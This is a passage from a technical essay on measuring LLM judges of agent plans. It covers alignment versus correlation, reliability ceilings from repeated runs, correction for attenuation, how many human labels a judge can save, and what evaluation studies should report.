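These percentages measure alignment, which is 100% minus the average gap between the judge's scores and the program's, not the share of correct verdicts. A judge that gave every plan full marks would have an alignment equal to the program's average score for the plans, even though its scores wouldn't distinguish better plans from worse ones. The table compares that strategy with the average of the six judges on hard queries.

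| Model that wrote the plans | Full marks for every plan | Judges without the reference | Judges with the reference | Judges without the reference, revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 84.5% | 84.3% | 84.6% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.0% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 80.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 77.2% | 81.4% | 81.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 65.5% | 70.6% | 76.2% | 76.2% |

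On Llama-3.3-70B's plans, the judges did no better than if they had given everything full marks. Part of the plateau may therefore come from lenient scoring, which the prompt encouraged by setting a default score of 1 for judges without a reference.

Missing information explains only a little of the shortfall. The program calculates its scores from the plan and the reference, so a judge with both could in principle come close to 100% alignment, but not reach it, because the program also gives scores that the judges can't, such as 0.33. Giving judges the reference raised average alignment on hard queries only from about 79% to 81%. Across all difficulty levels, it lowered alignment by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Extra information can't lower the highest alignment a judge could reach, so these two judges must have used the reference badly.

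Verma and colleagues suggest that Gemini relied too heavily on the reference. But when they substituted a reference from a different task, Gemini's alignment on medium and hard queries didn't change. If Gemini had been grading plans against the wrong reference, it would have rejected nearly all of them and its alignment would have fallen sharply. Perhaps having any reference made it stricter.

Some labels are also ambiguous. Verma and colleagues made queries harder by wording them more vaguely but kept the same reference plan, even though a vague request may have several reasonable answers. The program can also be too strict about order. In one task, an agent had to check whether a purchase was unusual by analyzing its time and amount, then combining the results. The agent analyzed the amount first, which makes no difference, but the program gave it 0.33 for order because two of the three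 calls were in different positions from the reference. The judge QwQ-32B gave it 1.

An annotator disagreed with 35 of 480 scores (7%) on a sample of 120 hard tasks. More than half of the disagreements were about tool arguments, usually because a plan included extra ones that the tool allowed but the reference didn't use. The true error rate could be higher, since annotators saw the program's score before judging it.

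The annotators' corrections lowered all six judges' alignment, by 6.9 points on average, even though the judges had seen the reference. This suggests that the judges shared some of the program's strictness, like the second judge in the example above. The size of the fall is doubtful, however, because correcting 35 of 480 scores can change alignment by at most 7.3 points, and four of the six reported falls are larger.

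There is also evidence that the judges share weaknesses. Without the reference, pairs of judges gave identical scores 92.6% of the time, and averaging all six judges' scores did no better than using the best judge alone. Averaging would have partly cancelled errors that differed between judges.

The revised prompt, which told judges to give 0.5 by default instead of 1, raised alignment by at most 1 point for the three models with the highest results and by 4 to 6 points for the other two. Verma and colleagues conclude that task difficulty is the main cause of the plateau for capable models. But the revised prompt's results match those with the reference almost exactly for all five models. This could be a coincidence or a mix-up between the two sets of results, so the test needs repeating.

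Rubrics give mixed results. With the reference available, a rubric with separate instructions for each measure raised Qwen3-32B's alignment by 4.8 to 6.5 points over a free-form prompt, including on hard queries. The instructions add no information about the plan, so the judge had not been using all the information it already had. When QwQ-32B judged a weaker model's plans, the rubric raised alignment by 3.9 points on easy queries but lowered it by 0.8 on hard ones. Changing the temperature or letting the judge reason at length made almost no difference.

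Shared leniency and poor use of the available information seem to matter more than missing information, with ambiguous labels adding to the problem. Alignment is a poor way to separate these causes because a judge can score well on it without distinguishing good plans from bad ones. Verma and colleagues have released all the verdicts, so other researchers can calculate the correlations for each model's plans.

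## Measuring the ceiling and reporting the correlation

Two studies from 2026 measured how well any predictor could have done. In one, the outcomes were highly predictable, but the predictors captured little of what was predictable. In the other, the human ratings were so noisy that even an excellent judge could have scored poorly against them.

### Splitting repeated results into halves

Duan's study of mathematics problems involves neither judges nor agents. The predictors are statistics available before training, such as how often a model already solves a problem. The outcome is how much the model's pass rate on that problem rises after reinforcement learning. But the procedure works for any outcome that researchers can produce more than once:

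1. Collect repeats from the same starting point. Duan took two small models and 18 trained versions of them, 16 of which other groups had released.
2. Measure each result precisely. Duan sampled 64 answers per problem from every trained model and usually 256 from each starting model, and kept problems that the starting model rarely solved.
3. Set aside repeats that aren't independent. This left five runs for one starting model and eight for the other.
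4. Split the runs into two halves, average the gains on each problem within each half, and correlate the two sets of averages across problems. Do this for every possible split and average the correlations.
5. Use the Spearman–Brown formula to adjust from half the runs to all of them, then take the square root.

For the model with eight independent runs, the ceiling of 0.90 implies that the two four-run averages correlated at about 0.68. The Spearman–Brown formula converts 0.68 to 0.81, and the square root of 0.81 is 0.90.

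Step 3 matters because related runs share quirks, and the procedure counts a shared quirk as something a predictor could have foreseen. Duan had trained two of the runs to imitate a third. When the analysis included all three, the common part of a single run's variance rose from 0.28 to 0.45.

The best predictors available before training captured 30% of the explainable variance for one starting model (95% interval 19% to 48%) and 24% for the other (14% to 38%). Noise can't explain results this weak. The gains of one model that a different group had already trained were a better predictor, correlating with a new run's gains at 0.52 and 0.34 for the two starting models, compared with 0.33 and 0.17 for all the earlier signals combined. Part of this advantage came from the shared baseline error described in the first section. With separate baselines, the correlations fell to 0.37 and 0.28, still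 higher than the 0.28 and 0.21 of the best single signals.

For an agent that either succeeds or fails, two runs per item give a rough estimate without any splitting. If D is the share of items on which the two runs end differently and p is the base rate, then

ceiling = √( 1 − D / (2p(1 − p)) )

With 12% disagreement, the ceiling is 0.87 when half the runs succeed and 0.58 when a tenth do.

An "item" here is whatever the evaluator has seen. To find the ceiling for a plan judge, researchers have to carry out the same plan twice. For an evaluator that reads half a transcript, they have to restart the agent from that point. They also have to check that each repeat is a new run. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, asked language-model judges to score the same responses several times and at first found that 99.8% of the repeats were identical, because the service was returning stored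 copies of its earlier answers. Anyone who missed this would have concluded that the judges were almost perfectly consistent.

### Ratings too noisy to show how good a judge is

In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) tested 33 judge configurations against workers' ratings of AI responses to tasks from their own occupations. The test set has 4,501 ratings from 901 workers, who rated how a manager would view each response on a scale from 1 to 9. Each response has only one rating, so when a judge and a worker disagree, the data can't show which is wrong.

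The researchers also compared average scores by occupation. To estimate how reliable the workers' averages were, they split each occupation's raters in half at random, 200 times. The median correlation between halves was 0.049. The Spearman–Brown formula raises this to a reliability of 0.093, which gives a ceiling of about 0.30 on the correlation.

One judge, a small model trained on earlier ratings, had a correlation of 0.254 with the occupation averages, about 85% of the estimated ceiling of 0.30. That ceiling is uncertain. The interval for the correlation between halves runs from 0.010 to 0.087, so the ceiling could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.40. Dividing 0.254 by those two values gives 1.8 and 0.63, so the judge could be excellent or only fairly good. Lyu and Thompson call their ceiling "assumption-dependent context", partly because it mixes differences between workers with differences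 between the few tasks in each occupation.

The reliability is low mainly because each occupation has only about three workers, so one strict rater can shift its average a lot. The 21 broader job families have about 40 workers each, and their averages have a reliability of 0.731, which gives a ceiling of 0.85. By the Spearman–Brown formula, each occupation would need more than a hundred workers for its average to reach a reliability of 0.8.

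Ratings this noisy can still show that one judge is better than another, because the noise lowers both judges' correlations by the same factor. Lyu and Thompson gave the same trained model a different prompt, which included a worked example and showed all the responses to a task together. The model's correlation with the occupation averages fell from 0.254 to 0.087. The interval for the fall excludes zero, and the correlation also fell with other tasks and workers. But neither correlation measures how good a judge is in absolute terms.

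### Should researchers correct for noise?

Dividing an observed correlation by the ceiling is the correction for attenuation that Spearman defended in 1910. It is mainly useful for comparing tests with different amounts of noise. In the first section, the fallible plan judge's scores had a correlation with outcomes of 0.56 when the tool was sound and 0.42 when it was flaky. After correction, both values are about 0.80, as they should be, because the judge hadn't changed.

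The correction assumes that errors are independent and that each repeat starts from what the evaluator saw. It is too small when the same errors recur in every repeat, and too large for a plan judge when the agent writes a new plan each time. If the judge's scores and the outcome labels contain the same errors, the correlation is already too high, and the correction raises it further.

Researchers have to estimate reliability, and when it is low, errors in the estimate have a larger effect on the corrected correlation. Suppose the observed correlation is 0.40 and researchers estimate reliability from 100 pairs of runs. If the estimate is 0.50, its 95% interval is about 0.34 to 0.63, which puts the corrected correlation between 0.50 and 0.69, a range that is still informative. If the estimate is 0.10, the interval includes zero, so the corrected value has no upper limit.

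Corrected values can therefore exceed 1. Some researchers report such values as 1, which hides a useful warning. A value well above 1 may be due to chance, shared errors or repeats that didn't match what the evaluator saw.

The most practical objection is that a corrected correlation usually doesn't match any decision a team will make. When a team uses a judge to accept or reject a single run, it gets that run's actual outcome, luck included, so the raw correlation describes how useful the judge will be. If an agent will reuse the same plan thousands of times, however, the team cares about the plan's long-run success rate, and correcting for noise in the outcome makes sense. Even then, correcting for randomness in the judge's scores makes sense only if the team will average several scores per plan.

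Researchers can avoid most of these problems by reporting the raw correlation and the ceiling separately, each with an interval. Readers can then calculate the ratio if they want it, and can see when the ceiling is too uncertain to divide by. This doesn't fix errors that aren't independent, so researchers should also report what they repeated.

### The ceiling is not the level of human agreement

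Researchers sometimes describe the agreement of a single human rater as the ceiling for an automated one. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) has unusually good data for distinguishing single-rater agreement from the ceiling. About 80 trained raters scored each English learner's fluency in recorded role-plays. Uehara, who works in industry, compared an automated scorer with the raters' average on 130 recordings.

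The average of 80 raters has a reliability of 0.979, so the theoretical ceiling is √0.979, or 0.99. A single rater has a reliability of only 0.371. Noise in that rater's own scores lowers the correlation too, so the expected agreement between one rater and the average is

√(0.371 × 0.979) = 0.60

Individual raters' agreement with the average of the other raters had a mean of 0.62 and a median of 0.73. The automated scorer, which combines measurements of speech timing with a language model's rating, reached 0.82. This was higher than 81% of the individual raters, but below the best rater's 0.88 and well below the ceiling of 0.99. Uehara treats the corrected value of 0.83 as an upper bound on the scorer's performance, not as an agreement it achieved.

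A school that wants to replace one rater should compare the scorer with individual raters, but a developer who wants to know how much the scorer could improve should compare it with 0.99. Stopping at 0.62 because that is "human level" would have missed most of the possible improvement.

Both limits depend on the size of the panel. With three raters of the same quality instead of 80, the reliability of the average would be 0.64, the ceiling would fall to 0.80, and the expected agreement of another single rater would fall to 0.49. When a program rather than a panel checks an agent's outcome, human accuracy does not limit how well an evaluator could predict that outcome.

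### How many true labels a judge can save

A team might estimate an agent's success rate without checking every outcome by having a judge score many runs and having people determine the true outcome for a small random sample of them. The team uses the sample to measure the judge's average error, then subtracts that error from the judge's pass rate on all runs. For example, if the judge passes 50% of all runs, but passes 52% of the sample when only 45% of it succeeded, the error is 7 percentage points and the corrected estimate is 43%. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) works out how much checking this method can save.

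The corrected estimate is right on average, even with a biased judge. It still varies from sample to sample because the judge's error varies from run to run. In the best version of the method, which gives a weak judge less weight, the variance that remains is a share 1 − r² of what the true labels alone would give. Here r is the correlation between verdicts and outcomes. The judge therefore makes each true label worth at most

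1 / (1 − r²)

labels. For pass-or-fail scores, Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased method can do better if it knows only the verdicts and labels.

| Correlation with outcomes | Most that one label can be worth | Labels needed to match 1,000 labels without a judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 1.09 | 916 |
| 0.50 | 1.33 | 750 |
| 0.70 | 1.96 | 510 |
| 0.90 | 5.26 | 190 |

A judge with a correlation of 0.29, as on scBench-Long, would save at most 84 labels in 1,000. A judge with a correlation of 0.70, the ceiling for the plan judge in the first section, would save almost half, which is the most that any judge of the same plans could save.

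These savings depend on the correlation over runs of the agent whose success rate the team wants to know. The figure of 0.29 pools 17 configurations, so the saving for any one of them could be larger or smaller. The savings also depend on the raw correlation rather than the corrected one. For the plan judge with the flaky tool, the raw correlation of 0.42 makes each label worth at most 1.21 labels, while the corrected correlation of 0.80 would wrongly suggest 2.78.

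The benefit can be small in practice. In Lyu and Thompson's data, the best judge explained 8.5% of the variance in individual ratings after calibration, a correlation of about 0.29. In theory, it could reduce the standard error by at most 4.3%. When they simulated combining various predictors with small samples of human ratings, the effect of the best version of the method on the estimate's standard deviation ranged from a 4% decrease to a 2% increase. A team using the method has to estimate the judge's weight from the same small sample, and the error this adds can cancel the whole gain.

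Dorner and colleagues also show that a judge can't reduce the number of labels needed by more than half if it agrees with the true outcomes no more often than the agent succeeds. That condition is likely to hold when the agent is stronger than the judge. On multiple-choice questions, with models from 2024, the reduction was less than half except when a leading model judged a much weaker one. The limit doesn't apply if judging is much easier than doing the task, as it may be for a judge that can run tests.

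A high rate of agreement between a judge and the outcomes doesn't guarantee that fewer outcome labels are needed. If an agent succeeds on 95% of its runs and a judge passes a random 95% of them, the judge's verdict will match the outcome on 90.5% of runs. The judge's pass rate equals the agent's success rate, but its verdicts have zero correlation with the outcomes, so they can't replace any labels.

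These savings apply only to labels, because a judge that reads transcripts still needs the agent to finish every run. If a program can then check the outcome with little effort, the judge saves nothing.

### Adding tasks, runs or judges

A team can also spend its budget on more tasks, more runs of each task or more judges. Each reduces a different error. Anand separated these errors for chat systems, each consisting of a model and a prompt. When several judges score several systems on the same questions, the error variance in comparing the systems is

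(system × question)/questions + (system × judge)/judges + (system × question × judge)/(questions × judges) + noise/(questions × judges × repeats)

Each numerator in parentheses is a variance. The second, system × judge, measures how much particular judges overrate or underrate particular systems across all questions. It isn't divided by the number of questions, so adding questions doesn't reduce it.

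Anand estimated these variances from about 350,000 judgments. For 42 systems answering questions from MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, a single judge's reliability could not exceed 0.60, however many questions it scored. That limit assumes the judge comes from a panel of nine that included a deliberately weak one. With a panel of only the six current models, the limit was 0.80. Reliability corresponds to a squared correlation, so the limits on the correlation are 0.77 and 0.89.

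Better instructions helped more than extra questions could. Anand first used a general scoring guide, then MT-Bench's own instructions, which include reference answers for some questions and a scale from 1 to 10. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 with 30 questions took 18 judges with the general guide and 3 with MT-Bench's instructions. Asking judges which of two answers was better raised the limit for one judge to 0.99, although this test covered only 11 systems. In these comparisons, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so judges need to see each pair in both orders.

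Adding judges brings a score closer to the average opinion of similar judges, but not necessarily closer to the outcome. If every judge accepts a strong agent's failures too readily, adding judges makes the score more precise but leaves it too high. Judges built on related models are especially likely to share errors. Anand found that judges from different model families disagreed about twice as much as judges from the same family.

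For agents, the scaffold can have the same effect as a judge. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analyzed 30,859 runs from 22 agent benchmarks. Rankings of complete agents, each a model with a particular scaffold, had reliabilities from 0.94 to 0.99, compared with 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of the underlying models. The model rankings were less reliable because some models do better with one scaffold than with another, and most of the benchmarks with published details had tested only two scaffolds. Adding more tasks, however many, would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097.

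Choosing more varied tasks helped more. For ranking models across many kinds of work, Hardy and colleagues project that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks would raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75.

Neither study shows what repeated agent runs contribute. Anand's repeats are apparently new judgments of the same responses, and Hardy and colleagues had too few repeated runs to separate run-to-run noise from other leftover variation. But the effect of repeated runs on an estimated success rate is simple to calculate. Suppose a team can do 600 runs, the variance of the outcome is 0.24, and half of that variance is between tasks.

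| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error of the success rate | Can the team estimate run-to-run noise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 2.0 points | No |
| 300 | 2 | 2.4 points | Yes |
| 200 | 3 | 2.8 points | Yes |
| 60 | 10 | 4.7 points | Yes |

Repeating tasks reduces precision because it leaves fewer tasks to average over, but without repeats a team can't measure the ceiling. Two runs per task are often a reasonable compromise. A team could also run 500 tasks once and repeat a random 100 of them.

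| More of | Reduces | Doesn't reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Luck in the choice of tasks; run and judge noise that averages out over tasks | A judge's bias toward one agent; the effect of the scaffold |
| Runs per task | Run-to-run noise | Luck in the choice of tasks; errors that recur in every run |
| Judgments of the same work by one judge | Randomness in that judge's scores | Its consistent errors; run-to-run noise |
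| Different judges | Errors particular to one judge | Errors that all the judges share; run-to-run noise |
| Scaffolds | Advantages that a model has only with one scaffold | Luck in the choice of tasks |
| Outcomes checked by people | Uncertainty about the judge's bias and about label errors | Run-to-run noise |

### What to report

Published papers rarely give readers enough information to apply any of this. Anand sampled papers that use language-model judges to compare systems and found that about one in five stated whether the researchers had repeated the evaluation. Fewer than half reported any measure of uncertainty.

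Confidence intervals should account for the tendency of runs of the same task to succeed or fail together. One way is to draw whole tasks at random with replacement, keep all the runs of each task drawn, and recalculate the correlation. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the correlations is the interval. The same samples give an interval for the ceiling.

The final item on the list should measure what the team will use the evaluator for. Correlation is a poor guide if the team wants to report a success rate, because it doesn't reflect how strict the judge is. Lyu and Thompson's workers found 61.1% of responses acceptable, while the judges' figures for the same responses ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%. In repeated tests on held-out tasks, choosing the judge that ordered responses best gave an average error of 10.5 points in the share of acceptable responses, compared with 5.8 points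 when choosing the judge with the most accurate share.

A simple baseline is also worth including. In the same study, a formula based only on the words in each response ordered 64.3% of pairs the same way the workers did, compared with 65.8% for the best judge that scored nearly all the responses. Researchers who try many judges or prompts should confirm the best one's result on data they didn't use to choose it.

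Suppose a team wants to know whether a judge should choose which plan an agent carries out. The agent writes four plans for each of 150 tasks, and the judge scores every plan. The agent then carries out each plan twice, for 1,200 runs in all. The figures below are invented.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| What the evaluator saw, and when | The task and the plan, before the first step |
| Unit of analysis | Single runs of one agent configuration |
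| Base rate | 40% of runs succeeded |
| Repeated runs | Two per plan. Runs of the same plan disagreed 21.7% of the time, and runs of different plans for the same task 28.9% of the time |
| Raw correlation, with an interval clustered by task | 0.47 (0.37 to 0.56) |
| Ceiling, with its interval | 0.74 (0.68 to 0.80) |
| Within-task correlation | 0.20 (0.12 to 0.28), with a within-task ceiling of 0.50 (0.40 to 0.58) |
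| Label audit | Two people rechecked 60 recorded successes and 60 recorded failures without seeing the scores. They found 3 and 6 errors |
| Measure tied to the decision | The plan the judge preferred succeeded in 48% of runs, compared with 40% for a random plan. The difference is 8 points (4 to 12) |

The ceiling of 0.74 follows from the formula for two runs. Runs of the same plan differ only because of noise, but runs of different plans also differ in plan quality, so the within-task ceiling is √(1 − 0.217/0.289). If the team had treated all 1,200 runs as independent, the interval for the raw correlation would have been 0.42 to 0.51, which is much too narrow.

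The raw correlation is 64% of its ceiling, but the within-task correlation is only 40% of its own ceiling, so the judge is better at recognizing easy tasks than at choosing between plans. The audit suggests that the true success rate is about 44%, because the check rejects some valid results. The team should see whether the judge tends to reject the same results.

The judge is still worth using if an 8-point gain is worth more than the cost of scoring four plans. If plan quality roughly follows a normal curve within each task, a perfect judge of these plans would raise the success rate to about 60%, so improving the judge could add up to 12 more points. To get beyond 60%, the team would have to improve the plans or make the agent carry them out more reliably.
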